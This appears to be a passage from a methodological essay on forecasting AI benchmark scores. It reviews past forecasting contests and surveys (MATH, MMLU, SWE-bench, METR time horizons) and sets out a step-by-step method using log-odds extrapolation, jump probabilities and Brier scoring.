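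Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in growth between two versions would take about 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. A forecaster is safest fitting a trend to results from a single version, even if that leaves fewer data points.

Costa's audit covered 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and 52 of its 71 main quantitative results came from METR's January version. Costa chose the systems by hand, so this proportion describes only that collection. Still, the 52 results share the same tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. This is a reason not to treat dozens of points on METR's chart as independent confirmations.

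The audit also found few ways to check what drives the trend. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, because most leading companies no longer publish enough information to estimate compute. None of the 35 models with freely available weights had a time horizon. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to slow therefore has little public data on how much the growth in time horizons would slow with it.

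Epoch AI's index is a partial check on METR's trend because it uses different tests. The index's best-fitting break falls in 2024, when METR's trend also appears to speed up. The speedups are similar in size, at 1.95-fold in Ho and colleagues' analysis and 1.75-fold for METR if its doubling time fell from seven months to four. Both measures rely mostly on tasks with clear right answers, so they could be wrong in the same way about other kinds of work.

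Data from inside companies point to slower progress on such work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. However, the records cover only four months at one company, and real tasks depend on context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. The combined measures are still more relevant to forecasting benchmark scores, because most benchmarks also consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers.

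## How well people have forecast benchmark scores

Human forecasters can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as which companies are training larger models and which methods nobody has combined yet. Since 2021, several contests and surveys have asked people to forecast benchmark scores months or years ahead. Most median forecasts were too low, and in the early contests the outcomes often fell outside the range forecasters thought likely. The forecasts in a survey about 2025 were much more accurate.

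### Steinhardt's contest in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. The table shows their forecasts for 30 June 2022, made about ten months ahead.

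| Benchmark | Record when the contest opened | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the system) | | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The video and image results fell near the edges of the forecasters' distributions, but the forecasters had given such scores a reasonable chance. The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, the forecasters considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

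Linear extrapolation would have been even less accurate than the forecasters. The MATH record hadn't changed since the benchmark's release in January 2021, and the 44% record on MMLU dated from September 2020. A line through the published records was therefore flat and gave the same predictions as the persistence forecast, 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. These were 43 and 24 points too low. The forecasters correctly expected faster progress, but their predictions were still 38 and 11 points too low.

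The forecast for MATH was 12.7%. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the date used to judge the forecast. If Google had published it in July, the record on that date would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of about 38 points too low. Even then, 12.7% would have underestimated what existing models could do, because a public OpenAI model could already score 19.1%.

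Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which made the forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without this limit. The actual MATH score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022.

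The Hypermind forecasters expected more progress than Steinhardt did. They predicted that the MATH record would reach 52% in 2025. He wrote that 50% might have been above the top of his own range, though he assumed they were right. By 2022, the record was already within two points of their 2025 forecast. The forecasters could have learned from other benchmarks that scores sometimes rise this quickly. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

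### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records for 30 June 2023. By that date, GPT-4 had raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics had scored 69.6% on MATH. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was slightly above it, at the 66th.

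Steinhardt judged that volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus were slightly more accurate than he was. The Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (Metaculus, 2022), had been open for less than two weeks when he compared its forecast with his.

The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his reasoning. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said at the time that this was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

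Simple extrapolation would have given mixed results. The table extends the rise between mid-August 2021 and June 2022 for another year.

| | Persistence forecast | Linear forecast | Log-odds forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3% | 100% | 95% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 68% | 95% | 87% | 86.4% |

The log-odds forecast was almost exactly right on MMLU but 25 points too high on MATH. Both extrapolations treated the size of Minerva's jump as a yearly rate, and on MATH both were less accurate than the persistence forecast.

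Steinhardt avoided this mistake partly by asking where further progress on MATH would come from. He estimated how much larger models, more mathematical training text and better step-by-step reasoning would each raise accuracy, then considered how many of these improvements would arrive within a year. When he reviewed the forecast, he found that he had named most of the right causes but had overlooked that developers would also train the larger models on more data. The method looks promising, but two questions are too few to show how well it works.

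### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Steinhardt's contest had only four benchmarks. In 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament on Metaculus, with 111 questions about AI and horizons from six months to more than six years. Some questions were about benchmarks, and others were about computing power, research papers or the economy. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023.

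Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's final probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. Over all the questions they were, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. An earlier Metaculus series, with 34 resolved questions, had shown no overall bias but was too small to divide by topic.

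The forecasts weren't very precise either. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecaster gave more probability to what happened. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far too optimistic, with the outcome below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen in the second range as in the first.

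Forecasts on questions that closed about two years before their outcome weren't clearly less accurate than forecasts on questions that closed less than a year before. However, Prieto's 95% interval for the change in score per unit of time runs from −0.002 to 0.002. If that unit is a day, an extra year could raise or lower the score by 0.7, which is as much as the average score. The tournament results therefore don't rule out a large loss of accuracy at longer horizons.

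Prieto also looked at the biggest errors and found no common cause. None seemed to result from a paper appearing just before the deadline, as the Minerva paper did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on long-term risks, in which they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, and others were experts in a relevant field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to AI results that later happened:

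| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. But a single strong language model can raise several of these scores, so the four surprises are not fully independent.

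Some superforecasters seem to have started from an old record. Participants in the first stage of the tournament typically submitted their forecasts in July 2022, shortly after Minerva came out. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, less than 5 points above the existing record. They raised their forecasts in the later stage, after talking with others. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have been more likely to know about Minerva.

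Updated forecasts still differed in width. The experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, twice as far from a perfect score as his 97.5%. In August 2023, the Metaculus forecast gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's.

Across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of forecasting no change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Most of the questions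 were not about benchmarks, so these results are only weak evidence of how well people forecast benchmark scores.

Surveys about less precise milestones gave similar results. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would gain various abilities. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated, though language skills arrived sooner than expected and robotics and game-playing skills later. In mid-2022, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

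### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already debated the Olympiad question publicly in November 2021. Christiano expects AI progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky expects it to be more abrupt. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their final probabilities that an AI would win gold in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

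Christiano had started at 4%. He doubled this to 8% after reading old exams and finding that contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. With four chances, an AI might get an exam that happened to suit it. At the time, the Metaculus forecast was also about 8%, though its question required developers to release the AI publicly.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met every condition of the bet, but the model had the underlying ability by the deadline.

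Yudkowsky was closer, though he had not said that gold was likely. Christiano calculates in his post how much credit each should get. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted both equally should now trust Yudkowsky's forecasts twice as much, a gain of one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's 92% would have beaten Yudkowsky's 84% by a factor of only 1.1, or 0.13 bits. Christiano would need seven or eight such successes to make up for one failure. A forecaster who gives jumps too little probability can therefore look slightly better for years before one event reverses the ranking. Christiano adds that neither had studied the question carefully, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

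### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast five benchmark records for the end of 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI reports that most respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were very different from a typical group of experts.

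OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 413 people in the final ranking, of whom 138 made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it. The starting scores in the table include o3's results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
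| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code that a system starts with and 1 is the performance of human experts, so scores are not percentages.

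These forecasts were far better than persistence on most of the benchmarks. On the four with percentage scores, the median forecast was wrong by 10 points on average, while persistence would have been wrong by 30. The 80% intervals were about the right width, containing the outcome 81% of the time on average. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals, though, and they may have been the more careful ones.

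The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the eventual score, and the median after o3 was around 10% above it. These errors largely cancelled out, so the combined forecast of 40% was almost exactly right. Linear extrapolation would have failed, because the record had risen from 2% to about 25% in six weeks and would have passed 100% by May 2025 at that pace.

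The starting score was also too high for a fair comparison, because it came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and in those o3 scored at most 18.7%. One Epoch AI researcher had expected the record to pass 50% and considered 75% a reasonable forecast, but later thought that o3 had influenced him too much. He had also relied on the problems' official difficulty levels, but models could sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

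On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected the score to keep climbing steeply until it was close to the limit. Some also noted that developers were working hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible. It doubts that faulty tasks kept the score down, because 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. However, OpenAI's later audit suggested a ceiling of about 84% for systems that haven't seen the solutions. If so, no system could have legitimately reached the median forecast of 88%.

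Some forecasters started from an older SWE-bench record of 55%, because AI Digest didn't update the figure until several weeks after opening the survey. The older figure should have lowered their forecasts, so it can't explain why the median was too high.

Respondents made the opposite error on Cybench, forecasting too little progress. Many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark because these might attract scrutiny. Others cited the difficulty of the tasks but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. The staff of the AI Futures Project, who tend to expect rapid progress, did better than most on Cybench but forecast too much progress on other benchmarks. Across the research-related benchmarks, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

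OSWorld is harder to interpret because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of tasks rely on live websites. Some of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% may therefore come from changes in the tasks. Epoch AI's interval figure may also predate a late correction that raised the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%.

The median forecasts implied log-odds gains of between 0.7 and 1.5 on the four percentage benchmarks, whereas the actual gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.1. Respondents were roughly right about the average rate of progress but underestimated how much the rate would vary between benchmarks.

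### Forecasts for 2026

Experts on another panel were much too cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

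That jump looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set had only 15 problems and that each of the top four models had solved one of them (6.7%). A forecast of 14% meant solving about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Chance also matters a great deal with so few problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five about 16% of the time. But the forecast was for the best score, so a lucky result counts in full.

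The panel was also cautious about METR's time horizons. On 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability was about 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

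The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon would double every 216 days after the survey began. Extrapolating METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale would have given a higher forecast for the end of the year, either 3.7 hours with the doubling time since 2019 (196 days) or 5.8 hours with the doubling time since 2023 (131 days).

Individual forecasters with good records made similar errors. In January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of roughly 40. She based this on the slower trend since 2019, with some allowance for recent acceleration. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that the forecast already seemed clearly too low by early March. She was judging from the trend, and METR's estimate of at least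 16 hours for Mythos didn't settle whether she was right.

On ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict future events, linear extrapolation seems to have been more accurate than the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated language models' scores and found they could match superforecasters in about a year. In the panel's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass that benchmark by 2028, earlier than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that this summary leaves out much of what the full survey found.

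The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The result is still tentative because it relies partly on a preliminary leaderboard that includes systems before most of their forecasts can be checked. It also concerns parity, which is easier to reach than a clear lead.

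The AI Digest survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, covers scores at the end of the year, so it can't yet show whether the 2025 survey's accuracy was typical.

### Where the errors came from

To compare forecasts from different contests, one can calculate how much of the eventual improvement the median forecast predicted:

share predicted = (forecast − starting score) ÷ (outcome − starting score)

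A perfect forecast gives 100%, and the persistence forecast always gives 0%.

| Forecast | Share predicted |
|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 13% |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (expert panel) | at most 28% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 55% |
| Cybench, 2025 (AI Digest) | 57% |
| OSWorld, 2025 (AI Digest) | 74% |
| RE-Bench, 2025 (AI Digest) | 94% |
| FrontierMath, 2025 (AI Digest) | 96% |
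| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 (AI Digest) | 177% |

Eight of the nine forecasts were too low. The MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro errors came mainly from jumps, with a single system producing most of the rise on each benchmark. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance of a large jump should still keep the median close to the forecast without one, but the upper end of the 90% interval should include the jump. The narrow distribution of the 2021 MATH forecast was therefore a larger mistake than its median of 12.7%.

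The Hypermind forecast for MMLU in 2023 looks more like a case of forecasters updating too slowly. The record had just risen by 24 points in less than a year, but the median forecast was for a rise of only 4.5 points over the next year. Some of those forecasts may have been left over from the previous round, which would also have kept the median low. The expert panel similarly assumed slower growth in time horizons than METR had already measured.

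Out-of-date starting scores explain less of the total error, although they are the easiest problem to fix. They matter most in the first stage of the persuasion tournament, where some superforecasters overlooked Minerva. Even an up-to-date public record can lag behind what developers know. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament avoided the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the model's release.

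After o3, forecasters instead overestimated scores on FrontierMath. Linear forecasts also err in both directions, but by more. On MATH, a linear forecast predicted no progress before Minerva and a perfect score a year after it. Human forecasts for both dates were closer to the actual scores.

It is hard to tell whether people have become better at forecasting benchmark scores. The 2025 survey attracted respondents who expected rapid progress, and two-thirds of them had just seen o3's results. The expert panel made larger errors a year later, but it had different people and forecast different benchmarks. The early evidence is also narrow, because Steinhardt's two rounds and the persuasion tournament all used MATH and MMLU, and Minerva and GPT-4 account for most of the surprises in all three.

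## Forecasting a score one or two years ahead

No formula predicts when a record will jump, but a forecaster can estimate how likely a jump is and how much it would change the score. A sensible order of work is:

1. Read the rules that will settle the question.
2. Build a series of past records that follow the same rules.
3. Update the latest score to reflect what existing systems can already do.
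4. Compare the persistence, linear and log-odds forecasts.
5. Estimate the ceiling.
6. Add a chance of a jump and a chance of a slowdown.
7. List specific improvements that could raise the score.
8. Widen the tails.
9. Score the forecast once the result is in.

### Reading the question

Forecasters who agree about what AI systems will be able to do can still disagree about a benchmark question, because the question's rules decide which results count. For example, Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the MATH benchmark on the closing day of the first round of Steinhardt's contest, just in time to count. When a large release is likely around the closing date, the forecast should therefore have two peaks, one near the old record and one near the expected new score.

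For June 2023, the forecast on Metaculus had a median of 76.3%, with the middle half of the distribution between 70.7% and 79.5%. The official result was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points but used training data the rules didn't allow. If that higher score had counted, the median forecast would have been slightly too low instead of too high.

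In August 2023, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked for the best score by 2025, but the 84.3% didn't count because a comment from early 2022 ruled out calculators and scripts. Many competition problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand options. However, one reader noticed that the text of Metaculus's 2022 question didn't exclude code tools. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8%, so excluding the tool made little difference in the end, but the rule could have decided a question about passing 80% by the end of 2023.

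The software around the model can matter even more than its tools. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with simple software, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. A forecast of the best score from any system therefore starts almost 30 points higher than a forecast for models run with simple, standard software.

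A cost limit makes a jump less likely because the first system to reach a high score is often expensive, as o3 was on ARC-AGI-1. Requiring an independent test can lower or delay the result, as happened with o3 on FrontierMath.

The benchmark itself may change before the question closes. The organiser of one prediction market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, had to clarify that only the original problems would count if the benchmark gained new ones. If nobody published a separate score for them, the organiser planned to use a best guess. A newer market with the same title relies on AI Digest's figure and assigns a score exactly on the boundary between two ranges to the higher one.

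It also helps to know who decides ambiguous cases. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt reserved those decisions for himself, although he was also one of the forecasters.

Sometimes a system is good enough to pass a threshold, but nobody reports a score that shows it. By June 2023, several ways of prompting GPT-4 would probably have raised its MMLU score, but nobody had formally tested them, so the record stayed at 86.4%. Akhtar and colleagues found that many leaderboards aren't updated regularly and may omit new models, and that one benchmark can have several leaderboards with different test conditions. If there is a 30% chance that a system could pass a threshold, and a 90% chance that someone would then publish a qualifying score in time, the forecast should be 27%.

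### Building a like-for-like series

The past scores used in a forecast should be measured under the same rules as the forecast question sets. Costa treats a score as the result of a model, a benchmark version, a prompt or harness, a computing budget, a judge and a date. Ideally, only the model and the date change within a series of scores.

When a benchmark gets a new version, a forecaster needs systems scored on both versions to convert old scores to new ones. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gain on MMLU went with an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro (a slope of 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16). In percentage points, a one-point gain on MMLU went with a 1.31-point gain on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that log-odds are the better scale for converting scores, but six systems are too few to be confident, and the two tests differ in content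 as well as difficulty.

Some benchmarks keep adding questions, so even an unchanged model's score can change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied this on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The error in predicting a model's score on next month's questions more than doubled when the latest available score was twelve months old rather than one month old. Where possible, forecasters should retest the old record holder on the current questions.

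The latest score may need updating if nobody has tested the newest models. The forecaster can run the benchmark on them or estimate their scores from similar benchmarks. Otherwise the forecast may start too low, as it did for MATH before Minerva.

### Comparing the simple forecasts

Suppose a benchmark's record score has risen from 10% to 30% in a year, and developers have tested all the newest models under the same rules. In log-odds, that is a rise from −2.20 to −0.85, or 1.35 units.

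| Method | Forecast for one year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 30% | 30% |
| Linear | 50% | 70% |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 100% | 62% | 86% |
| Log-odds, ceiling of 90% | 60% | 80% |

The choice between linear and log-odds extrapolation matters more here than the ceiling, but the ceiling matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Lowering the ceiling to 90% reduces the one-year forecast by 2 points and the two-year forecast by 6.

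An audit of a benchmark's faulty tasks is usually a better guide to its ceiling than the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (also S-shaped) and a straight line to past records. For MMLU, the best fit was a logistic curve with a ceiling of 94%, but it was barely better than the line, scoring 25.9 against 27.0 on a measure of fit where lower is better. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the best curve had an impossible ceiling of 104%.

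The starting scores can matter as much as the method. If the benchmark has 50 tasks, the first record of 10% means a system solved five of them. If it had solved three, the log-odds forecast for next year would be 74%, and if it had solved seven, 53%. Scores of 0% and 100% have no log-odds, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) replaces them with values slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

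### Adding a jump

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A forecaster has to account for them separately, which is easiest when the forecast is a probability, such as the chance that the record in the example will pass 80% within a year.

The log-odds forecast for next year is 0.50, and a score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the record would have to beat the forecast by 0.88 units to reach 80%. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 units, that gap is 1.26 standard deviations, and the chance of reaching 80% next year is about 10%.

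Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a jump that adds 2 units to the forecast. With the jump, the chance of passing 80% is 94%. The overall chance is a weighted average:

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 94% = 31%

A one-in-four chance of a jump therefore triples the probability, although the most likely outcome is still that the record stays below 80%. Both jump parameters are assumptions, so it is worth varying them:

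| Chance of a jump | Jump of 1 unit | Jump of 2 units | Jump of 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| 25% | 22% | 31% | 33% |
| 40% | 29% | 44% | 46% |

The chance of a jump matters more than its size. Increasing the jump from 2 units to 3 makes little difference because 2 units are almost always enough. The standard deviation matters less when a jump is possible. Raising it from 0.4 to 1 unit increases the probability from 1% to 19% if no jump can occur, but only from 26% to 36% if one can.

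Leaderboard data could replace some of these assumptions. A forecaster could take many one-year periods from similar benchmarks, ideally ones close in age and difficulty, make a log-odds forecast at the start of each, and count how often the result exceeded the forecast by at least 1 unit. The step sizes Erdil and Sevilla measured could also help, although they describe single records rather than yearly gains.

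The existing evidence is only a rough guide. Ott and colleagues' survey suggested a burst rate of about 6% a year, if the average history lasted four years. With jumps of 2 units, that rate would give a 15% chance of passing 80%. Minerva raised the MATH record by 2.6 units, while AlexNet beat the straight-line forecast by only 0.4. These famous jumps show what sizes are possible, but not how often jumps happen, because people remember them for being large.

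### Adding a slowdown

Progress could also slow because developers lose interest, the remaining tasks are harder, or no better model arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the record gains only 0.3 units, a 25% chance of the 2-unit jump, and a 55% chance of ordinary progress, each with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The slowdown lowers the chance of passing 80% only slightly, from 31% to 29%, but the chance that the record stays below 40% rises from 7% to 17%. The median forecast is now 65%, and the 80% interval runs from 32% to 94%. With ordinary progress alone, the interval would run from 40% to 80%.

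A normal distribution also gives some probability to scores below the current record of 30%. Since the record can't fall unless someone withdraws or corrects it, that probability counts as the chance of no new record. It is 8% here, mostly from the slowdown.

### Looking for specific improvements

A trend line can't reflect a method that already works on another benchmark, so the forecaster should look for specific ways to raise the score. To forecast MATH scores, Steinhardt asked why Minerva had done well, which of its mistakes looked easy to fix, and how much more technical text developers could train on. He also considered other methods, such as programs that check answers.

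He then estimated how often such improvements arrive by counting the papers since the start of 2019 whose language models had set records on a broad range of tasks. He found six, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive independently at a constant rate, there is an 18% chance of none in the next year. A forecaster could use a figure like that to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

Specific knowledge sometimes matters more than the trend. Korzekwa gives the example of the second transatlantic telegraph cable, which was almost as large an advance on the first cable as the first had been on sending mail by ship. But the first cable worked extremely badly, and the second was about as good as a typical high-performance cable of its day. A forecaster at the time should have asked when someone would fund and lay a normal cable. Likewise, if a benchmark's record belongs to an outdated model, the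 forecaster should ask when someone will test a good one.

Forecasters risk counting the same improvement twice. The past trend already includes the effect of larger models and better methods, so expecting more of them is not a reason to forecast a faster rise. A new method that raised scores by 20 points on three similar benchmarks last month is a better reason, because the trend doesn't include it yet.

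Even after this, the distribution is probably too narrow, because the forecaster will have missed some possibilities. The four percentage benchmarks in AI Digest's 2025 survey gained an average of 1.4 log-odds units, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. This spread suggests that the 0.7 used in the example isn't overcautious, although it differs from forecast error because a forecaster also knows each benchmark's history. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 increases the chance of a score above 80% from 29% to 32% and lowers the bottom of the 80% interval to 30%, which would mean no new record.

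### Two years instead of one

A two-year forecast has a larger absolute error than a one-year forecast but a smaller error relative to the expected gain, because large and small steps have more time to average out. Suppose a new record arrives every six months, and the gains are independent, with a mean of 0.675 units and a standard deviation of 0.5. After one year, the expected gain is 1.35 units, with a standard deviation of 0.7, or 52% of the gain. After two years, the expected gain is 2.7 units, with a standard deviation of 1.0, or 37% of the gain.

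This works only if the average rate of progress stays the same. If the rate doubles six months from now, the forecast will be 0.7 units too low after one year and 2 units too low after two. A trend break is also more likely over a longer period. If the chance is 15% a year, it is 28% over two years. Any error in the estimated rate also adds the same amount to the forecast error each year.

In the example, the log-odds forecast for two years ahead is a score of 86%. The chance of passing 80% is 68% without jumps and 82% with a 25% chance of a jump each year. Adding a 20% chance that progress stays slow for both years, with no jumps, lowers the 82% by 16 points, to 66%. The possibility of a slowdown hardly mattered for the one-year question.

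### When a straight line is good enough

The linear and log-odds forecasts are almost the same in the middle of the scale, if the score isn't rising too quickly.

| Record last year and now | Linear, one year ahead | Log-odds, one year ahead | Linear, two years ahead | Log-odds, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 22% |
| 10%, 30% | 50% | 62% | 70% | 86% |
| 40%, 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 69% |
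| 80%, 90% | 100% | 95% | 110% | 98% |

For the record that rose from 40% to 50%, a straight line is adequate even two years ahead. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% described how scores depend on capability about as well as an S-shaped curve did. But they compared the two on scores left out of the fit, which doesn't test how well a line through past records predicts future ones.

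The choice of scale also matters less over a short horizon. Three months ahead, the record that rose from 10% to 30% would reach 35% if the score were extrapolated linearly and 38% if its log-odds were. Over that period, the chance that nobody sets a new record may matter more than the choice of scale.

Linear extrapolation also requires enough past records to show how much they usually vary around the line, and fairly steady attention to the benchmark. If four companies have reported scores at every release for two years, the next year's records will probably arrive at a similar rate. The old trend is a poor guide if the companies have only just started reporting scores or are about to stop.

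A straight line is a bad choice near the floor or the ceiling, with only two or three records, or just after someone announces a new method. After such an announcement, a line fitted to the old records misses any lasting acceleration, while a line through the two latest scores may project a one-off jump forward as if it were the new yearly rate. Forecasting both possibilities and weighting them, as in the jump example, is safer.

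### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters need a rule for judging probabilities afterwards, because a single result rarely shows that a forecast of 29% was right or wrong. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score to someone who states their true belief. One example is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the record passes 80%, a forecast of 29% scores 0.50 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. If it doesn't, they score 0.08 and 0.01.

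If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p = q, so the Brier score is proper. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of the square would not be proper, because a forecaster who believed 29% would do best by stating 0%.

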